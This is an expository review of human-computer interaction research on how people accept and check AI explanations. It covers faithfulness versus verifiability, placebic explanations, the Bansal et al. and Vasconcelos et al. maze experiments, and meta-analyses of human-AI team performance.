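# How people accept and check the explanations AI systems give

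## What it means to accept, check and judge an AI explanation

AI systems often give a reason along with an answer. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may highlight the words that most affected its choice. A chatbot may justify its answer in a paragraph, list sources, or display the step-by-step text it generated before answering, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. All of these count as explanations. In principle, an explanation helps a person notice when the AI is wrong, and researchers in human-computer interaction have run many experiments to test whether it does. They show people right and wrong AI answers, with or without explanations, and record which answers people accept and how thoroughly they check them first.

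In explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making models' decisions understandable, "explanation" usually means an account of how the model arrived at its output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in its broader, everyday sense, for details that support the answer, whether or not the model used them to reach it. Most of what a chatbot writes under its answer is an explanation in this sense.

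Kim and colleagues let participants consult ChatGPT on questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. Suppose a chatbot answers yes, and adds that Paris held the Games in 1900, 1924 and 2024 and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. The reader has to accept or reject the answer, and can do so with or without first looking up a list of host cities.

### Four senses of a good explanation

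The Olympic explanation is true, which is the most obvious way for an explanation to be good. Researchers judge explanations by three other qualities. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, add verifiability, which is how far an explanation lets a person check whether the answer is correct.

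An explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others. The chatbot's list of dates is true, convincing and simple to check, but it may still be unfaithful. The model may have produced "yes" because texts about the Olympics mention Paris more often than Tokyo, and generated the dates afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), even a correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

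If the explanation were instead "Paris has a longer Olympic history than Tokyo", it would be true and sound relevant, but its verifiability would be low because it gives the reader nothing to count. If the chatbot claimed that Paris held the Games in 1900, 1924, 1936 and 2024, the claim would be false, because Berlin was the host in 1936, but many readers would find it plausible. It would also be quite verifiable, because anyone who compared the dates with a list of host cities would find both the mistake and the right count. Fok and Weld give the numerical weights of a large linear model as an example of an explanation that is faithful but of no use for checking. The weights show exactly how the model computed its output, but nobody could use them to establish that the output is right.

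Verifiability depends on the task as well as on the form of the explanation. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that highlight text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace, so a reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights several phrases of praise. The review does contain those phrases, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, so a reader has to read to the end to find out that the classification is wrong.

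Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because its faithfulness has legal consequences. Fok and Weld argue that for an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People, too, often reach an answer quickly and justify it later, and the justification can help a listener check the answer even though it does not match how the speaker found it. The disagreement is largely about what the explanation is for, since the judge needs to know why the model made its prediction, while the person with the Olympic question only needs the right count.

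Experiments on acceptance cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Asking readers to rate faithfulness does not help, since a reader who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

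Researchers who want to vary faithfulness therefore have to build an AI whose workings they know. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. A heat map on each graph highlighted the part that supposedly decided its class. Depending on the participant's group, the highlighted part overlapped with the part that actually decided the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants used the heat maps to predict the AI's decisions. Their predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large losses of faithfulness therefore affect what readers learn about a model. But the experiment measured understanding rather than acceptance,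 and ordinary users rarely get 20 rounds of feedback.

### Wrong answers and bad explanations

The quality of an explanation is also a separate matter from the correctness of the answer. If "good" means only that every statement in the explanation is true, the Olympic question yields these four combinations:

| | Every statement is true | One statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer ("yes")** | Paris: 1900, 1924, 2024. Tokyo: 1964, 2021. | Paris: 1900, 1924, 1936. Tokyo: 1964, 2021. |
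| **Wrong answer ("no")** | Paris: 1900, 1924. Tokyo: 1964, 2021. | Paris: 1900, 1924. Tokyo: 1940, 1964, 2021. |

The explanation at the bottom left omits the 2024 Paris Games but contains no false date, so a reader who checks each date will find no error. Fok and Weld call cases where an AI errs for a credible reason "plausible but wrong", and consider them a main reason explanations fail to reveal errors. They call the case at the top right "right for the wrong reason". A reader who notices that Paris did not host in 1936 has caught a real mistake, but would be wrong to change the answer to "no". Even a reader who doesn't change the answer has to work out the count from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

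Many experiments vary only whether the answer is right and use whatever explanations the system produces. Baer and colleagues found just three earlier studies that had directly manipulated the correctness of explanations, all comparing correct explanations with clearly incorrect ones. When only the answer varies, it is hard to tell whether readers are responding to the answer or the explanation. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the correctness of the AI's answer affected participants' ratings of explanation quality more than the type of explanation did, so those ratings may in large part be judgments of the answer.

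A better explanation does not necessarily protect people from accepting a wrong answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that highlight features with ones that justify a decision by showing similar examples, and concluded that high-quality examples can deceive people when the AI's advice is wrong. To separate the effects of the answer and the explanation, an experiment has to vary them independently. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 400 moral scenarios, pairing sound or flawed reasoning with verdicts that matched or contradicted a benchmark's label. "Right" has a weaker meaning there than in the Olympic case, because people can reasonably disagree with the benchmark about a moral question.

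### Measuring acceptance

A person accepts an AI's answer when they adopt or endorse it, as seen in what they decide. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, from underreliance, which is rejecting a right one.

Discrimination is a useful summary of both. It is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 50 percentage points. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything has a discrimination of zero. Individual studies also use their own scores for how well people sort good output from bad, such as a balanced verifiability score and a false trust rate.

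Good discrimination does not guarantee good results. The usual standard for results is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Fok and Weld imagine a task of sorting images into 1,000 categories, with an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. With this AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Both discriminate perfectly, but their results differ because after rejecting a wrong answer, they still have to find the right one. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no questions, because rejecting "no" means answering "yes".

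Fok and Weld also object to defining overreliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is clearly sensible, yet under this definition the person overrelies whenever they accept one of its rare wrong answers. Fok and Weld would rather call reliance appropriate when the AI can be *expected* to do better than the person. This is a strong objection to judging a single decision by its outcome. It is a weaker objection to comparing acceptance rates across many answers to see whether adding an explanation made people accept more of the wrong ones.

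People also sometimes agree with an AI by coincidence. Someone who remembers three Paris Games would answer "yes" without any help, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the AI's. Most researchers now ask for an answer before revealing the AI's, as did 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Researchers can then look only at cases where the two answers differ. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

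The sequence is somewhat unrealistic. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) showed participants the AI's recommendation from the start, on the grounds that people commonly see such advice that way in practice. The same study used "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of decisions that agree with the AI when it is right and differ from it when it is wrong, which is the same as decision accuracy. Other researchers use the phrase to mean discrimination between right and wrong advice, and one can rise while the other falls.

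### Measuring checking and trust

Checking is any act that tests an answer or its explanation, such as opening a source, working through a step or redoing the task. A person's final decision to accept or reject an answer shows little about whether or how they checked it. Two people may both accept the right answer to the Olympic question, one after consulting a list of host cities and the other after reading only the word "yes".

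Experimenters therefore look for indirect signs. Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked on sources and how long they spent on each task. A click shows someone opened a page, though they may not have read it. Time is harder to interpret, because a slow reader may be checking carefully or just confused.

A more direct method is to ask people whether the explanation contains an error, as Park and colleagues did. This measures how people judge the explanation itself, but it also prompts them to look for errors they might otherwise have ignored. Of those who saw sound reasoning, 15.5% said it was faulty, so the share of people who flag flawed reasoning has to be compared with that baseline. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that a yes-or-no answer does not show that anyone examined the reasoning sentence by sentence.

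Studies also use self-reports, in which people rate their trust, their confidence or the usefulness of the explanation. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected ratings of some kind alongside behaviour. These ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, partly because trust is a general attitude towards a system, while acceptance is a decision about one answer. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or may have to use a system they distrust.

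Trust ratings can also reflect only the flaws people notice. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants who spotted a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 on average on a seven-point scale. Those who missed the error averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 average among people who had read sound reasoning. Similarly, in an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings tracked how well they could predict the AI only in the group given fully correct explanations. If that holds more widely, self-reports are least informative when explanations are bad, which is when researchers most need them.

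For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors in addition to confidence and trust. Some studies still measure only what people say they would do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for instance, measured participants' stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions and called it "intended reliance" to distinguish it from actual acceptance.

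### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

Even a study that measures behaviour can mislead if it reports only how many decisions people got right. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 70 correct judgements. With explanations, the same user accepts 76 of the right answers but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones. The total rises to 80 correct judgements, even though the user catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

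The user has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination falling from 25 points to 15. The number of correct judgements still rose, which makes the explanations look like a clear success, but it rose because the user accepts more of everything and most of what the AI offers is right.

Change only the AI's accuracy, so that half of its answers are wrong, and the result reverses:

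| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Discrimination | Correct judgements if AI is 80% accurate | Correct judgements if AI is 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without explanations** | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 70% | 62.5% |
| **With explanations** | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 80% | 57.5% |

In general, if *p* is the AI's accuracy, the share of correct judgements equals *p* × (acceptance rate for right answers) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance rate for wrong answers). In this example, explanations add 20 points to the acceptance of right answers and 30 points to the acceptance of wrong ones. The gain and the loss cancel when 20*p* = 30(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. The explanations therefore raise the user's accuracy if the AI is right more than 60% of the time and lower it if the AI is right less often. An experiment's result thus depends partly on how accurate the experimenter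 makes the AI.

The 80% case shows no complementary performance either. The user with explanations gets 80 judgements right, as many as someone who accepts every answer without reading it. One criterion in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* treats reliance as excessive when people accept more answers than the AI gets right. This user accepts 92 answers, and the AI gets 80 right. But by the definition in *Does More Advice Help?*, the user's "appropriate reliance" has improved from 70% to 80%.

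High acceptance also limits what a person can contribute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a user who accepts two thirds of its answers. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers the user rejects. As acceptance approaches 100%, joint accuracy approaches the AI's own accuracy. In the example above, a user who accepts 92 answers and rejects 8 could get at most 88 right, even if all 8 rejected answers were wrong.

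Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of how accurate people's decisions were. People could to some extent tell when the AI was right, and adding an explanation made no significant difference to that. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that some other studies found improvements because the AI was much better than the people, in which case an explanation may raise accuracy simply by encouraging blind trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, accordingly treat how much people rely on an AI and how good their decisions are as distinct but interdependent.

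A finding that explanations improved people's decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was right and how people's acceptance of its wrong answers changed. A reader who knows the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers can recalculate the effect for an AI of any accuracy. The result is only a first estimate, because it assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates if the AI erred more or less often, and people who keep running into wrong answers may well become more cautious.

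## Explanations that raised agreement with wrong predictions

People may accept an AI's answer more readily because it comes with a reason, even if the reason has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Psychologists observed a similar effect in requests between strangers about forty years before researchers tested for it with an AI system.

### Reasons that say nothing

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked each of them to let her or him go first. Some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a copying machine. Langer and colleagues called the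 empty reason "placebic", after the placebo in medicine.

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The share of people who agreed was as follows:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
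| **Large favour** | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. The real reason still seemed to help with the large favour, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree to small favours out of habit, as long as the request has the form of a request plus a reason, and pay attention to the content once agreeing requires some effort.

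The well-known small-favour result rests on 14 of 15 people agreeing instead of 9 of 15. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, used the same method in four studies. In the first, with 82 people, some reasons produced less compliance than others, which suggests that people take in more of what they hear than the original result implies.

The large-favour condition suggests that people look harder at a reason when more is at stake, but they may not do so with an AI's answer. Someone at a copying machine can see how much inconvenience saying yes will cause. Accepting an AI's answer is usually the easy option, and problems appear only later, if the answer turns out to be wrong.

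Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to eat something else if it didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

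Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain the recommendation was. The other ten saw empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones.

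This experiment varied the explanation but not whether the advice was right. The salad was neither a right nor a wrong choice, so the four people who picked it accepted the advice but did not necessarily overrely on it. The groups were also so small that the difference between four people and none could be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the results statistically.

The empty explanations also had some content. In one, users read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the meal. Three people in this group turned down the salad but said they knew that the algorithm promised a better result with it. Some of the four who chose it may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

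Poor explanations can also reduce people's trust in an AI system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

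A misleading explanation can make even correct advice less useful. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with a misleading explanation. For example, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the word that did not belong in a list, but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Participants solved fewer puzzles correctly when a right answer had a misleading explanation than when it had a sound one, but they were not significantly less confident in their decisions. The misleading and sound explanations belonged to different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

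### An AI no better than its users

By 2020, many experiments had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than the people using it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Participants would have done better by accepting every prediction, so an explanation that only made them agree with the AI more often would still have improved their accuracy.

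Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which blind acceptance would not pay. They measured how well people did without help in a pilot study, and then gave a new group an AI of about the same accuracy:

| Task | Items | People alone, in the pilot | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
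| Logic questions of the kind used in the US law school admission test (LSAT), with four options | 20 | 67% | 65% |

When people and an AI are equally accurate, they can do better together than either does alone, provided they make different mistakes. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for the three tasks and assigned roughly 100 to each condition. In the review tasks, they paid an extra bonus to anyone who got more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. Participants learned after every item whether they had been correct.

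One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score, such as 62.7%. The remaining groups saw the prediction, the confidence score and an explanation, so the experiment measured what an explanation adds to a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues compared three ways of explaining:

- **Explaining the prediction.** For a review that the AI called positive, the interface highlighted the words that counted most towards "positive".
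- **Explaining the prediction and the runner-up.** The interface also highlighted, in another colour, the words that counted most towards "negative".
- **Adaptive explanations.** The interface explained only the prediction when the AI was confident, and both options when it was not.

Some of the highlights for the reviews came from LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a single prediction. For comparison, one of the researchers picked out a short, convincing phrase for each side by hand. Highlighting words doesn't help much with a logic question, so the LSAT explanations were written arguments of one or two sentences. For the right options, a researcher condensed the explanations in a test preparation book. The book had none for the wrong options, so the researcher wrote an argument in favor of each, keeping the same tone and making it about as concise.

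When the AI chose a wrong LSAT answer, participants read an argument for it that a person had written to sound as convincing as the argument for the right answer. The experiment varied the type of explanation and included both right and wrong predictions, but it never tested a good explanation and a flawed one for the same answer.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

The AI helped on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time, while those who saw the AI's predictions and confidence scores reached 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. The same assistance raised accuracy by a relative 2.2% on the book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT questions. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the beer reviews, accuracy with an explanation of the prediction was 88%, not significantly different from the 89% without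 one.

Participants tended to do better if they saw an explanation of the AI's prediction when the AI was right, but worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in both cases, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the overall result.

The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and wrong about 8, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 makes up for a loss of more than five points on the 8. On the LSAT questions, where the AI was right 13 times and wrong 7 times, a one-point gain makes up for a loss of just under two points.

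Bansal and colleagues saw this pattern first in a pilot with beer reviews and again in the main experiment, but they tested only overall accuracy for significance, without separating right and wrong predictions. They also had no group with empty explanations, which Eiband and colleagues had recommended as a baseline, so it is unclear whether the specific words the AI highlighted persuaded participants or whether seeing any highlighting was enough.

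The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, participants who saw an explanation of its prediction were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, and the feedback after each item confirmed them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less, though they note that other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for the beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT questions. One participant followed the AI's advice at first but stopped after two wrong answers.

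Few people seem to have used the explanations for checking. In the sampled comments, 138 participants said they had used the explanations, 29 said they used them to read faster, and 17 said they used them to test the AI's reasoning. People don't always describe their own behaviour accurately, but skimming would help explain the result, since a skimmer can miss a complaint at the end of a review. Testing the AI's reasoning was especially rare on the LSAT questions, perhaps because it takes more effort there. Vasconcelos and colleagues later used mazes to test whether people accept wrong answers because checking is too much work.

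Using hand-picked phrases instead of LIME's highlights did not solve the problem. Among participants who saw adaptive explanations of beer reviews, 53% found the phrases useful, compared with 38% for the highlights. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either task. The person who chose the phrases had looked for convincing ones, and many reviews contain convincing phrases for the wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should aim to inform people rather than convince them.

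This experiment used small text classifiers, which are far weaker than current chatbots. But Kim and colleagues later found that explanations from language models also made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

### Did adaptive explanations help?

Adaptive explanations were meant to keep the benefit of explanations when the AI was right and avoid the harm when it was wrong. The pilot had suggested that explaining only the prediction worked better when the AI was right, while showing evidence for both options worked better when it was wrong. An interface can't identify the wrong predictions directly, but they tend to come with low confidence. Bansal and colleagues therefore had the interface show evidence for both options on the half of the reviews where the AI was least confident (below about 89%).

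In each set of reviews, the threshold put seven of the AI's eight errors in the low-confidence half, along with 18 correct predictions. The high-confidence half contained the other error and 24 correct predictions.

As intended, participants agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence items when they saw evidence for both sides than when they saw evidence only for the prediction. On the beer reviews, when the AI was wrong, participants made better decisions with adaptive explanations than with explanations of only the prediction. Adaptive explanations also led to better decisions when the AI was right, compared with always explaining both sides. These effects were smaller on the other tasks, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any of them than with a confidence score alone.

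Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method gave no warning about the AI's high-confidence errors, and people who became suspicious of a low-confidence prediction still had to work out the right answer themselves. Doubting the AI could also lead people to reject correct answers. Of the 25 low-confidence predictions, 18 were right, so a participant who rejected them all would have caught only seven errors.

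Participants in the experiment always saw the AI's prediction before they could form their own view, which may have anchored them to it. They were all online workers doing tasks that needed no special training, so the results do not show whether experts would respond the same way.

### Pooled results across many studies

The results of a single experiment, even a large one, may depend on its tasks and participants. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, including Bansal and colleagues'. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare studies that used different scores, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a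 medium one.

On average across these experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

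Performance did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI gave an explanation, whether it showed its confidence, or what type of participant took part. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to emphasize explanations less and instead study how to divide work between people and AI.

The meta-analysis is consistent with what Bansal and colleagues found, but it is not direct evidence that explanations increase overreliance. It pooled measures of performance, such as accuracy, and did not separate right AI answers from wrong ones. It also largely compared experiments that differed in many other ways. The results varied widely, and sampling error explained almost none of the variation in the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone.

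Some of this variation may come from whether people had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, from 148 results). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, from 24 results), although the plausible range, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes no benefit.

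This makes sense if people need feedback to learn which explanations to distrust, as participants may have done with the book reviews. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to feedback or no feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone feedback, and people and the AI together did better than either did alone, whether or not people saw explanations. An experiment like that produces a positive result for explanations with feedback, even though adding explanations to a confidence score didn't improve performance. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

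A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched the literature, selected papers and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern barely changed from 2024. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

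People gained more from AI, relative to working alone, in experiments where it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Humans also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

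Even if explanations did cause the larger gains, people may not have become better at recognising wrong answers. The gains from AI were larger in experiments where it outperformed people, and there people can do better just by accepting more of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link with explanations only for the comparison with people working alone. The new meta-analysis, like the 2024 one, also does not separate right AI answers from wrong ones.

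## Maze experiments on when people bother to check

People may accept a wrong answer because finding the mistake takes more effort than it seems worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed this explanation as an alternative to the view that overreliance comes from cognitive biases or misplaced trust. They point out that people override automated suggestions when it matters, for example by ignoring a suggested auto-reply when writing an important email to their boss. They tested the explanation in five studies in which a total of 731 online workers solved mazes with help from a simulated AI.

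### The costs and benefits of checking

In the researchers' model, a person can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the AI's answer and explanation. Each option has drawbacks, mainly the effort and time it takes, and benefits, such as a bonus or professional success. People weigh these, not necessarily consciously, and choose the option that seems most worthwhile. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

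Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the model in words. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a formula for a similar choice. Someone who checks an AI's work pays for the check, and also has to redo the task whenever the check reveals an error. If the AI costs nothing to use, is right with probability *p*, and the check catches every error, the expected cost is:

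cost of checking + (1 − *p*) × cost of doing the task alone

Here is the formula applied to mazes, with invented times and an AI that is right 80% of the time:

| | Solving the maze alone | Checking the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard maze, path drawn on it** | 60 seconds | 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 seconds |
| **Hard maze, path described in words** | 60 seconds | 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 seconds |
| **Easy maze, path drawn on it** | 6 seconds | 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 seconds |

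Only the drawn path on the hard maze saves time. Accepting the answer without checking it is faster still, but leads to a mistake one time in five. Avoiding those mistakes is worth an average of 10 cents per maze if a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents if it earns one cent, which hardly justifies 17 seconds of work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore expected explanations to help most on hard tasks, easier explanations to help more than harder ones, and higher pay to reduce overreliance. They suspect that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, as with the written arguments that Bansal and colleagues gave for logic questions.

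### Checking a path and checking a summary

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one. The AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw a highlighted path leading to it. This path was legal if the AI was right and went through a wall if it was wrong.

A person checking a highlighted path only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They can ignore the dead ends and side passages that take up most of the time when solving a maze from scratch. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take an extremely long search but checking a proposed one is quick.

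Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the maze research, describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the AI's work was as hard as doing the reading task. A summary may leave out an important qualification or misstate a sentence anywhere in the passage, and nothing in the summary shows where to look. The reader has to go through the passage to check the summary, and by then could have answered without the AI.

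The maze studies varied whether the AI's answer was right and how the AI explained it, but did not vary the explanation's quality independently of whether the answer was right. Wrong answers always came with a visibly illegal path, and participants never saw a convincing explanation for a wrong answer or a faulty path to the right exit.

### Harder mazes and harder explanations

The first study had 340 participants. Half worked on a mixture of small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), and half on large ones (50 × 50). Within each half, 85 people saw only the AI's answer and 85 also saw the highlighted path. They practised with feedback, then worked without it. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies.

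Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance on large mazes, but not on small or medium ones. In an exploratory analysis, it also made people's decisions on large mazes more accurate.

The second study tested a more difficult explanation. Another 170 people saw the path as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the 170 people who had seen highlighted paths in the first study. On medium and large mazes, people who read the directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who saw no explanation.

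Vasconcelos and colleagues chart the rates of overreliance and report the differences as estimates from a statistical model. Their size implies that the estimates are log-odds, so the table converts them to odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5.7 would mean, for example, that people accept 59% of wrong answers without a highlighted path and 20% with one.

| Comparison | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
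|---|---|---|
| **Small maze: no explanation vs. highlighted path** | 1.2 times as high | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| **Medium maze: no explanation vs. highlighted path** | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| **Large maze: no explanation vs. highlighted path** | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| **Medium maze: written directions vs. highlighted path** | 5.1 times | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| **Large maze: written directions vs. highlighted path** | 5.1 times | 2.0 to 13.1 |

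Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would make no difference on small mazes, and they consider this prediction confirmed. But the interval for that effect is so wide that explanations could still have a large effect in either direction. They also did not directly test whether the highlighted path helped more on large mazes than on small ones. The evidence that the path helps on large mazes is much stronger than the evidence that it helps because those mazes are harder.

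The written directions did not increase overreliance, even among people who didn't trace them. This suggests that people don't trust an AI more simply because it gives a reason.

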